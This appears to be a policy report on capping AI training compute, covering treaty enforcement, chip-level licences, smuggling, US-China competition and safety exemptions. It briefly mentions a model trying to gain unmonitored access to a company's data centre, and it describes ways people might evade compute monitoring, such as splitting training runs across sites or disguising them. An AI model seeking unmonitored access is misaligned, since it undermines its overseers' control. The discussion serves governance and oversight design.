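Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Military and intelligence facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the treaty easier to accept, but the most obvious hiding places would get the lightest inspection.

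The 16-chip threshold is far below what satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. To find the smaller clusters, they rely on each country's police, sales records and whistleblowers, who could get asylum abroad. The United States would in effect depend on Chinese police to find clusters in China, and China would depend on American police to find those in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover how each country would check the other's enforcement.

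The draft's system of challenge inspections has a serious gap, because either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. They are the only two initial members of the Executive Council, which approves inspections by consensus. A veto would look suspicious, but inspectors still couldn't enter. The draft also limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year, while the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres big enough to hold 100 H100s, so inspectors would need good intelligence about where to go.

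The same consensus rule applies to changes in the cap. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the cap has to fall every year, both governments would have to agree to each reduction. Writing the schedule into the treaty would avoid this, since a country that wanted to stop the cap from falling would then have to persuade the other.

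### When somebody breaks the treaty

A country with a complaint first notifies the other country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that doesn't settle the dispute, it goes to the Council. Members would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions against a country that is building superintelligence or refuses to join. They could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. Concentrating chips in known places makes them easier to disable.

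Threatening to attack data centres that break the cap might work against a small country that needs imported chips. The threat is much less convincing against China or the United States, since attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Each government would have to believe the other would take that risk over a training run, possibly on uncertain evidence. The proposal by Scher and colleagues depends on leaders who sign such a treaty fearing superintelligence enough to make the threat credible.

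The draft treaty leaves the chips in existence, so a country that openly withdrew could start a large training run at once. It lets the Council limit yearly chip production to keep such a country from having a large stockpile. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which would give other countries years of warning, but thought too much useful AI would be lost.

### A limit built into the chip

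Hardware could enforce a cap without an inspector watching every job. The most ambitious design, which Ansari reviews, is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. This processor monitors all instructions and data going to or from the AI chip, so it can count the operations and combine counts from many chips without double-counting.

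Suppose a developer wants to train on 10,000 chips under a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The regulator issues a signed digital licence that gives each chip an allowance of 10^21 operations. The guarantee processor deducts from the allowance as the chip works. The allowance runs out after about 29 days at 40% of rated speed, and the processor then blocks further work until a new licence arrives. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

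A lineage cap is harder to enforce through chip licences, because a model's compute count has to include training done on other chips, perhaps years earlier. The chip would need a trustworthy record of the starting model's history. It would also have to distinguish training from running models for customers, or the licence would limit both.

A different design spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Disabling them all would be harder than disabling a single guarantee processor, but no single enclosure would protect them.

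None of this exists yet as a finished product. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, a cap falling threefold a year from 10^25 FLOP would be between 2.4 × 10^22 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 could perform the lower amount of computation in 44 days.

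The idea would still be useful despite the long wait. A guarantee on every chip works even when one chip is enough to break the cap, at which point satellites could no longer help. But millions of older chips without the device would remain, so governments would still have to find them or wait for them to wear out.

A government that signs the licences could shut down a rival's hospitals and banks along with its AI research by withholding a renewal, if they all relied on the same chips. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of the engineering. One proposed remedy is to require approval from several governments. But if every government has to approve a renewal, any one of them can shut everybody down by refusing, and if a majority is enough, a bloc can shut down the minority. A chip could be programmed to keep running unless the governments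 agreed to stop it, but then a cheat might need only one ally to block the shutdown.

China would also have a strong reason to avoid chips with an off-switch that foreigners control. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chinese policymakers already have incentives to build a fully self-reliant semiconductor supply chain.

### Training spread over many sites

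Developers usually train a large model in one place, because the chips exchange data constantly and ordinary connections are too slow. New methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. Ansari reports that start-ups have used such methods to pre-train models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds.

If one of those models was trained on a trillion tokens, its training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.6% of the illustrative cap, so it is little evidence that anyone could secretly do a training run of 10^25 FLOP this way. But if the cap fell sixfold a year, it would be 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP by 2030, and a run of this size, which start-ups have already spread across continents, would exceed it.

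A low cap is harder to enforce because training can be split across small sites. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290 H100s, or 18 sites with 16 chips each, and every site would be too small to be monitored under MIRI's proposal. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 180 such sites. Slow connections between sites would increase both site counts.

MIRI's draft would make it illegal to evade the cap by splitting a training run across sites, because it counts chips that train together as one cluster, wherever they are. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored group of chips and would ban research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would still have to detect the split run, which would be difficult because workload classifiers become less accurate when a developer splits a job between providers, and no single site would use a suspicious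 amount of electricity. Tracking chip sales looks like the better defence, because somebody has to buy the 290 chips.

Another proposal would limit how fast chips can communicate outside an approved group, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster from small ones. Progress in distributed training makes such a limit less useful every year.

### Smuggled chips

Chips are hard to track once they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. Even 100,000 would be enough for about 34 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. The tenfold range also means that nobody outside the smuggling trade knows how many unregistered chips the people enforcing a treaty would have to find.

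Some of the chips travel through third countries. Customs data can expose suspicious flows, and location checks could reveal diverted chips. Both work better for future sales than for chips already sold. Ansari nevertheless reports an assessment that export controls have been mostly successful in curbing the spread of the best chips. But export controls only have to keep a rival short of computing power, whereas a cap fails if even one sufficiently large cluster escapes it.

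### Whether a national cap hands over the lead

Without a treaty, a country could cap its own developers and hope that others follow. The usual objection is that China wouldn't. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, according to *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays Reuters.

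An analysis by ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They train on the output of American models, buy older datasets cheaply, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to follow and slow down too.

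The first number comes mostly from Epoch AI's comparison of release dates. It may be too low, since American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. The second number starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the Americans a lead of 13 months, but the institute thinks Chinese developers make up about half of it through distillation. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds.

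The 13 months does agree with a simple calculation. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the conservative rate mentioned earlier, then

lead in years = ln(compute advantage) / ln(10)

For a 16-fold advantage, the formula gives 14 months. It also shows why ChinaTalk expects moderate restrictions on compute to leave part of the American lead intact, since a company that gives up half its compute falls back by less than four months. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about requiring companies to hold back finished models for testing, because that also delays Chinese developers in copying them.

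The illustrative cap is a severe restriction. If leading American runs take about 10^27 FLOP, as assumed earlier, the cap would cut them a hundredfold, which is worth two years by the same formula. That is more than the entire American lead, even if Chinese developers could copy nothing. If Chinese runs are a sixteenth the size of American ones, they take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times what the cap would allow in the United States. Existing American models would stay legal and might remain the world's best for a year or so, but American companies couldn't legally build better ones at anything like the same scale.

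So the objection is weak against mild pacing but strong against a low national cap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules cost too little to decide the race, and that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. That may be true of the rules it discusses, but the argument doesn't extend to a hundredfold cut in compute. A government acting alone could keep its cap at or above the size of the largest Chinese runs, but the cap would then rise as those runs grew and would protect much less.

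ChinaTalk's conclusion also depends on Chinese developers continuing to follow American ones. They might not, partly because American companies are trying to stop them. Anthropic says its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China as much. ChinaTalk doubts that it will last, because resellers offer access through proxies and distillers can still see a coding model's actions when its reasoning is hidden.

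Chinese companies might also choose to stop copying. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that copying can close the gap but will hardly let a company get ahead. This supports ChinaTalk's claim that Chinese developers currently depend on American work, but it also suggests that at least one large company wants to end that dependence. A long American slowdown would give it time to do so. A further argument, that Chinese researchers use compute more efficiently, is weaker, since developers with more chips can run more experiments and also learn from China's published advances.

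### Moving abroad

A developer could also escape a national cap by training in another country. Ansari notes that cloud customers can move to providers in countries with looser rules. A cap that applied only to data centres inside the United States would encourage this, so the statute should cover American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they train. It could also ban US sales of any model trained above the cap.

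A company that moved its headquarters would escape the first rule but not the second, and it would still need chips. As long as the United States and its allies control the supply, they could refuse export licences to countries that let developers exceed the cap. MIRI's treaty similarly includes a presumption against selling AI chips to countries that haven't joined. It also covers work split between countries, such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its part.

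Researchers can move abroad more easily than data centres can. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the United States could lose its lead by pushing out Chinese researchers. A strict cap would give some of them another reason to leave, and they would take their knowledge of the best algorithms with them.

### Prospects for an agreement with China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With an agreement between the United States and China but no worldwide enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist.

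American supporters of pacing often want a bigger lead first. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and that they should keep the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, the need for a bigger lead can justify putting off a cap forever.

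A bigger US lead may not make Beijing more cooperative either. According to Noahpinion, China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a pattern in which China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and tighten control when they feel strong. If the pattern holds, China would be least willing to restrain its own companies when it is far behind. Both views could be right, since a government might sign a treaty that binds its rival while doing little at home, but the treaty would then depend on verification.

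China has slowed its developers before. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and handled the first approvals. Testing since then has mostly covered political and social content. The same officials could turn their attention to dangerous capabilities if they came to see AI-enabled cyberattacks as a comparable threat.

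Some Chinese commentators regard the American debate as an attempt to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Sputnik from China's Global Times, said that no company will really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down". Amodei's essay gave him some grounds for suspicion, because it called for both pacing and tighter chip controls on China.

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with steps that require less trust. The two governments agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. They could next exchange confidential lists of data centres, notify each other before large training runs, and test methods of monitoring chip use at a few sites. In such a test, engineers could disguise a training run as customer service to see whether the inspectors notice.

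## Designing an exemption for developers with strong safety practice

A cap of 10^25 FLOP limits careful and careless developers equally. Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions, but Dalrymple's scheme and MIRI's treaty both allow them.

An exemption gives companies a reason to invest in safety beyond avoiding punishment. It may also make the cap easier to maintain, because a company with a legal route to a larger model has less to gain from cheating or from lobbying for repeal. But very few companies can afford to train far above the cap, and if all of them qualify for the exemption, the cap won't restrain any of the companies it was meant for.

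### Five kinds of permission

The narrowest permission is a licence for one training run. The developer describes the planned model and submits a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how governments could introduce such licences in stages. They would first require notice of large runs, then a risk assessment before each run, and eventually government approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. With a run licence, the regulator can judge a specific plan but has to repeat the work for every model.

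A government could instead certify the company and give it a higher cap, say 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for every model it trains. The conditions could come from Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which, according to The Decoder, would require developers to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator. Certified companies could plan years ahead, but the regulator would be trusting them with models they haven't designed yet, and each company could train any number of models up to the higher cap.

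Exempting only a single joint project would keep every company under the cap. In 2023 Miotti and two co-authors proposed one such project, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti also co-wrote, includes an international laboratory called GUARD.

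In Belfield's version, the United States, its allies and private companies would start with a pilot project, scale up investment according to the results, absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. It would also end the race between exempt developers, which tempts them to hurry. However, nobody outside the project would have a comparable model for checking its work, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. The project would also need its own limit, because without one its managers would decide how large a model is safe.

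Another approach is to exempt an activity, such as safety research, whoever does it. This suits a rule that limits activities, like Dean and Larsen's cap on capabilities research. It works poorly for a cap on single training runs, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP to study deception could be as capable as one trained for sale. Much safety research doesn't need the exemption, because testing, monitoring or examining an existing model mostly involves running it, and the illustrative cap counts only training.

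The government could also raise the cap for everyone once researchers pass a stated safety test. If each test raised the cap threefold, as in the milestone rule described earlier, researchers would have to pass two tests before anyone could train with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials could not favour a company, but careless developers would get the higher cap because of other people's work. Amodei's September essay suggested something closer to a run licence. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a possible checkpoint system in which a model that reached a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use.

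### More chips in return for security

The United States came close to trying certification in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule for exports of advanced chips. The rule left the closest American allies largely unrestricted, kept China and Russia shut out, and limited how much computing power all other countries could import. A company could get a much larger allowance by becoming a "validated end user", which meant satisfying American officials that its data centres were secure.

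Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* analysed a draft from December 2024. Under the draft, a country could import the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s in 2025, while a validated company could build a cluster of about 40,000 at first and 320,000 by early 2027. The rule the government published on 15 January 2025 capped each country at about 50,000 H100s for the three years to 2027, but kept the figure of 320,000 for a validated company over two years. One company with approved security could therefore obtain more than six times as many as all the ordinary buyers in a country combined.

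In return, a company's data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US federal security standard that requires yearly third-party audits. Companies from the United States and its close allies also had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country, down from 10% in the draft. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

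Officials also set the draft's allowances to keep validated clusters about 12 months behind the largest ones the government expected companies to build, according to Transformer. A training cap could similarly give certified developers a higher limit that still stays a fixed distance below the level thought to be dangerous.

The exchange was never properly tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Nobody found out whether companies would have met the standard, or whether officials would have refused those that didn't. A company that had spent money to qualify lost its advantage when the general limit disappeared. Certification under a training cap would have the same problem if companies thought the cap might not survive the next election.

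The conditions also covered only part of what people mean by strong safety practice. They were meant to stop rivals from stealing or diverting chips and models, so a company could have passed every audit and still trained a model it couldn't control.

### Exemptions that shrank

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a much longer record of exemptions. It required developed countries to phase out methyl bromide, a gas farmers used against soil pests, by 2005. Farmers without a good substitute could apply for a critical-use exemption.

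Under a 1997 decision by the treaty's members, a use was critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Applicants also had to keep emissions low, and their country had to show that it was working on substitutes. Growers applied to their government, which combined the requests into a nomination for a stated number of tonnes. An international committee of experts reviewed the nomination and recommended an amount, and the treaty's members then decided.

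The United States was the largest applicant. Its figures fell like this:

| Year of use | US nomination (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Approved amount as a share of 1991 use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,800 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2008 | 6,420 | 5,360 | 21% |
| 2011 | 2,390 | 2,060 | 8% |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 0.9% |

The American exemption was discouragingly large at first. In 2005, the first year of the ban, it exceeded the 2004 general limit for developed countries, which was 30% of the 1991 level, although part of the exemption came from stockpiles. It then shrank almost every year, and the United States sought no exemption after 2016. In the first three years shown, the reviewers and the treaty's members cut the American request by only 11% to 17%. Most of the decline came from the government asking for less as growers switched to other methods.

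The treaty has another exemption for methyl bromide, for treating traded goods so that they don't carry pests abroad. It has no limit on quantity and requires no yearly nomination. Worldwide use under it stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year while the critical uses dwindled. The two exemptions aren't fully comparable, since importing countries often require the treatment, but the difference suggests that a safety-research exemption should have a limit on quantity.

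For the illustrative cap, the statute could limit all exempt runs to a combined 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027, enough for four runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, and halve that limit each year. Developers would compete for a shrinking allowance. The pressure to enlarge it would probably be stronger than it was for methyl bromide, because farmers found substitutes, while AI companies are likely to want more compute every year.

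The treaty's test of need would also be useful, because a safety case deals only with whether a model is acceptably safe. Critical-use rules required applicants to show that they couldn't manage without the exemption. That would be difficult for a developer whose product would work nearly as well with a model that complied with the cap.

### A developer asks for 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company wants to train a model for medical research with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the illustrative cap, starting on 1 January 2027. It plans to use 20,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed, so training would take 72 days and cost about $70 million at $2 per chip-hour. For simplicity, suppose also that the licensing agency accepts applications before the cap takes effect.

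The applicant should be the legal entity that will control the finished model, and it should name its owners, its cloud provider and any partners. Its file would contain:

- a compute count for the whole lineage, including any older models that supply training data;
- predictions of the model's loss and its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, at several points in the run;
- a safety case covering the four risks in Anthropic's framework, which are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research;
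- a plan for protecting the model and the training methods from theft;
- an explanation of why a model below the cap wouldn't do.

The security plan may be the hardest to write. Belfield describes five security levels from the research organisation RAND and says that in September 2024 no company met the third, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could steal an algorithm from a company that never deploys or even builds a dangerous model. A safety case that covers only the model would miss this risk.

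The company could strengthen its application by first training a smaller model, just under the cap, with the same methods. This would add a fifth to the total compute, and outside evaluators could test the smaller model. They would still have to judge what a further fivefold increase in compute might do.

#### Who decides

The running example gave the licensing agency no say in how much anyone may train, but a run licence gives it some. Westover warns that complicated safety cases, with no agreed standard for judging them, leave room for favouritism. Lifland and colleagues also think that a malicious government could abuse permission based on safety cases more easily than a compute limit that applies equally to every company.

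Lifland and colleagues suggest appointing several independent risk assessors, each with the same access to the company as an employee. Each assessor would estimate the risk over a stated period, and the government would combine the estimates using the same weights for every company. As an example, they give a limit of roughly 1% existential risk (human extinction or permanent loss of control) per month per company. They call this enormously high compared with aviation, where American rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It is unclear whether anyone can estimate such risks reliably.

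For the illustrative cap, an independent panel could decide each application and publish its reasons. Its members should have no past or present financial ties to the applicant. The statute would set the largest run they could approve and the yearly total for all exempt runs, so that a lenient panel couldn't effectively abolish the cap by granting many licences. If the panel missed its deadline, the application would fail.

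#### How far above the cap

A larger run uses up some of the safety margin. In the earlier safety-margin calculation, two years of algorithmic progress lower the estimated dangerous level to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by January 2027. That is 11 times the compute of a run at the cap, but only 2.2 times that of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP run, so the safety case for the larger run has to make up for the lost factor of five.

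The company can reasonably reply that its model should be weaker than Grok 4, which people have used since July 2025. This holds if algorithms improve threefold a year, because matching Grok 4 in January 2027 would then take about 10^26 FLOP and the company wants to use half that. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, matching Grok 4 would take only 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the new model would be stronger. If they improve 16-fold, the new model would use more than six times the compute needed to match Grok 4. Tests on the smaller model would help show which rate is closest to the truth, because they would show how good the company's methods are.

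The panel could approve the run in steps. A cautious panel might license 2 × 10^25 FLOP and promise only to consider the rest:

| Total training so far (FLOP) | Reached on day | Margin below the assumed danger level | Permission needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 15 | 11 times | None if results match the predictions |
| 2 × 10^25 | 29 | 5.6 times | New decision by the panel |
| 3.5 × 10^25 | 51 | 3.2 times | New decision by the panel |
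| 5 × 10^25 | 73 | 2.2 times | Training ends |

This is less convenient for the company, which has to pay for idle chips or find other work for them while the panel deliberates. The panel could give the company some certainty in return by publishing the tests and passing scores before the run starts.

#### How long the permission lasts

A licence that never expires gets more generous as algorithms improve. If the company waited a year and its methods became three times as efficient, the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP would train a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in January 2027, which is above the assumed danger level. So the licence should lapse if training doesn't start within a month or two. A company that needs longer can apply again with new evidence.

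The licence should also state its limit in FLOP instead of as a multiple of the cap. In the running example, the cap will have fallen to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP by July 2027, so a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP will be nearly nine times the cap.

Later training of the finished model also needs a limit. The limit could be a total of 10^24 FLOP, the same allowance as for the large models that existed before the cap. Training beyond that would require another application.

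#### Monitoring and revocation

During the run, evaluators inside the company would compare the logs with the declared compute and test the model at each step in the table. Amodei has argued that evaluators with permanent access can check whether a company follows its stated practices, including in its training pipelines, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In practice, companies have withheld some access to protect their secrets, as Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A licence would make access a condition of continuing the run, giving evaluators much more leverage than they have under a voluntary arrangement.

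The training run should stop if the model scores well above the prediction on a test, such as one of hacking, because the safety case was about a weaker model than the one in training. Lifland and colleagues think companies may need explicit plans for this, and for catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. The company also has to name someone with the authority to carry out the plan.

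The agency could revoke the licence if the company made a false statement in its application, had a security breach or refused access, or if a discovery undermined the safety case. The company would have to stop training immediately and put the unfinished model in secure storage. It could appeal, but training of that model should not resume during the appeal. If the appeal failed, the agency could order the company to return to the last version that passed its tests or delete the model.

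Revocation works only while the company controls every copy of the weights. The licence therefore has to forbid publishing them, and probably sending them to partners. As a further penalty, Belfield suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance, which could hurt a large developer more than a fine.

On this evidence, the company should probably get the first 2 × 10^25 FLOP if its security is good and its smaller model showed no alarming behavior. The argument for the full amount is much weaker because it depends on the lowest plausible estimate of algorithmic progress.

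### Letting safety work start early

Anthropic is already trying an activity exemption, though from a waiting period rather than a compute cap. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company committed to waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), security and other safety problems can begin immediately.

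Amodei also wants a legal waiting period for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The waiting period would stop companies from using a much more capable model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Other uses would remain legal, so safety work wouldn't need a separate exemption.

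The carve-out lets safety researchers use the company's best model two weeks, or perhaps three months, before capabilities researchers, who must use an older one until then. A strong model is useful for finding weaknesses in software, and a company can't study a new model's behaviour without running it. A total ban on internal use would delay this work along with the capabilities research it was meant to slow.

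The effect on progress is modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

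Häggström reaches a similar estimate with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models come before the point of no return, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days, which he considers pitiful. He assumes, as a best case, that no progress happens during the waits, but research with older models would continue, and some capabilities research with the new model might continue under the name of safety research.

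Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. An exemption should protect this kind of work. But Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research didn't stop. He thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

### Where safety research ends

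Any exemption for safety work needs a way to recognise such work. One test is the researchers' purpose, which Anthropic applies to itself in its 14-day rule. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't commit to having anyone outside check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model or publish the log. Purpose is also hard to check after the fact, since a researcher who sincerely wants to make a model safer can make it more capable in the process.

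A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers developed it partly to align models with what people want. It then became a standard way to turn raw language models into useful chatbots and helped make them a commercial success. An exemption based on the purpose of the research would have covered much of this work.

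Dean and Larsen's definition, which treats research that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, would have caught it. But that definition leaves little room for safety research. Even in their hypothetical example of a disclosure with pacing, research with minimal effect on capabilities gets only 11% of the compute, and safety work that also improves capabilities must compete with everything else for the capabilities allowance. Research's effects on capabilities are also hard to know in advance, so the people classifying the jobs have to guess.

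Lifland and colleagues, as described earlier, would instead require publication, so that nobody has to sort safety research from capabilities research. In their detailed version, a company would at first devote about 5% of its compute to published safety research, a small enough share to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities. The company would publish the results and nearly all the code, but could withhold code that revealed a model's design. Researchers could ask an auditor to let them withhold more, and the auditor would make sure they still published any progress on capabilities. If this produced useful safety research without much progress on capabilities, the share could rise to 25%.

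Publication works badly for some of the most valuable safety work. A company can't sensibly publish a list of unfixed holes in its own security, or full instructions for the biological attacks it tests its models for. For research that stays private, Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in its frontier models, and that the government adjust the required share of safety compute if the gains are large.

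They also considered exemptions for a rule that lets companies use only older models in AI research. Ideally, they would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but they would drop the exemptions if companies abused them or the rules became too complicated. Another of their options is to require each company to publish how much compute it allocates to safety, and to forbid safety research with the rest. This would stop a company from calling any inconvenient job safety research.

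Auditors will make mistakes whichever test they use, so the size of the exemption matters. At a company with 100,000 H100s, 5% of the compute is 5,000 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips perform about 6.3 × 10^25 operations a year, enough for six training runs at the illustrative cap. A 25% share would be enough for more than thirty. The cap on single runs therefore has to apply to safety research as well. A team that needs a larger model for its experiments should apply for a licence like anyone else.

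## Judging whether a developer's safety practice earns an exemption

An exemption for careful developers works only if outsiders can tell which developers are careful. Events in 2026 suggest this is difficult. The companies with the best reputations for safety had some of the year's most alarming incidents, and several weakened their promises to stop.

### Why a careful developer might deserve more

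A uniform cap can discourage safer methods. Lifland and colleagues imagine companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a developer using them could train a model no better than one a competitor using the less safe algorithms could train with 10^24. A licence for 10^26 FLOP would remove that penalty without letting anyone build a more capable model. This is a good argument for licensing a particular method if the licensing panel can check that the developer uses it, but not for trusting a company with more compute because it has behaved well before.

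Careful developers also argue that they do more good at the front of the field. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that holds back alone can lose its position. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was delaying its next model.

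Whether cautious developers lose the lead to careless ones depends on what the careless ones are allowed to do. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives an example with two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the other country is certain to rush, but rushing raises it from 10% to 50% if the other country holds back.

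The same reasoning applies to companies. If a cap binds every developer in a country, careful developers no longer need to press ahead for safety's sake, because their domestic rivals are held back too. Exempting several of them would restart the race. They would still have a safety reason to stay ahead of foreign developers whom the cap doesn't cover.

A cap could also hinder safety research. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, says the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Carlsmith similarly warns that the strictest shutdowns may block the alignment research they are meant to allow time for. But researchers can still study the large models that the illustrative cap leaves in use, and Carlsmith also notes that a company that drops out of the race could spend more of its resources on safety. The research argument probably justifies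 an occasional licence for an experiment that needs a larger model, but not a higher cap for the whole company.

### Why critics want no exceptions

Yudkowsky's refusal to allow exceptions makes sense if nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable model, because a careful company's model would then be as deadly as anyone else's. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. Westover writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

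A developer can reply that it doesn't have to make that case if it can show that the planned model will be too weak to be dangerous. Tests on smaller models can help show this. The argument is reasonable for a model well below the danger level, but it stops working as models get stronger, and nothing yet replaces it. It therefore supports only a modest, temporary exemption.

Another objection is regulatory capture, which R Street, a free-market think tank, describes as industry steering regulation to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's November essay on these grounds, arguing that regulation aimed at companies that can afford large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and keep everyone else out.

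Exemptions make this problem worse because an exempt company benefits from a strict cap on everybody else. A company licensed to use several times the cap might lobby to tighten the cap and keep its exemption. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes a subtler form of influence, in which companies shape how governments oversee them by adopting technologies that appear protective.

But regulators can be captured without an exemption too. Under a uniform cap, every large developer would lobby for a higher number, and an exemption at least gives some of them a reason not to. In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want rules that don't systematically disadvantage cautious developers, but also want to avoid a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

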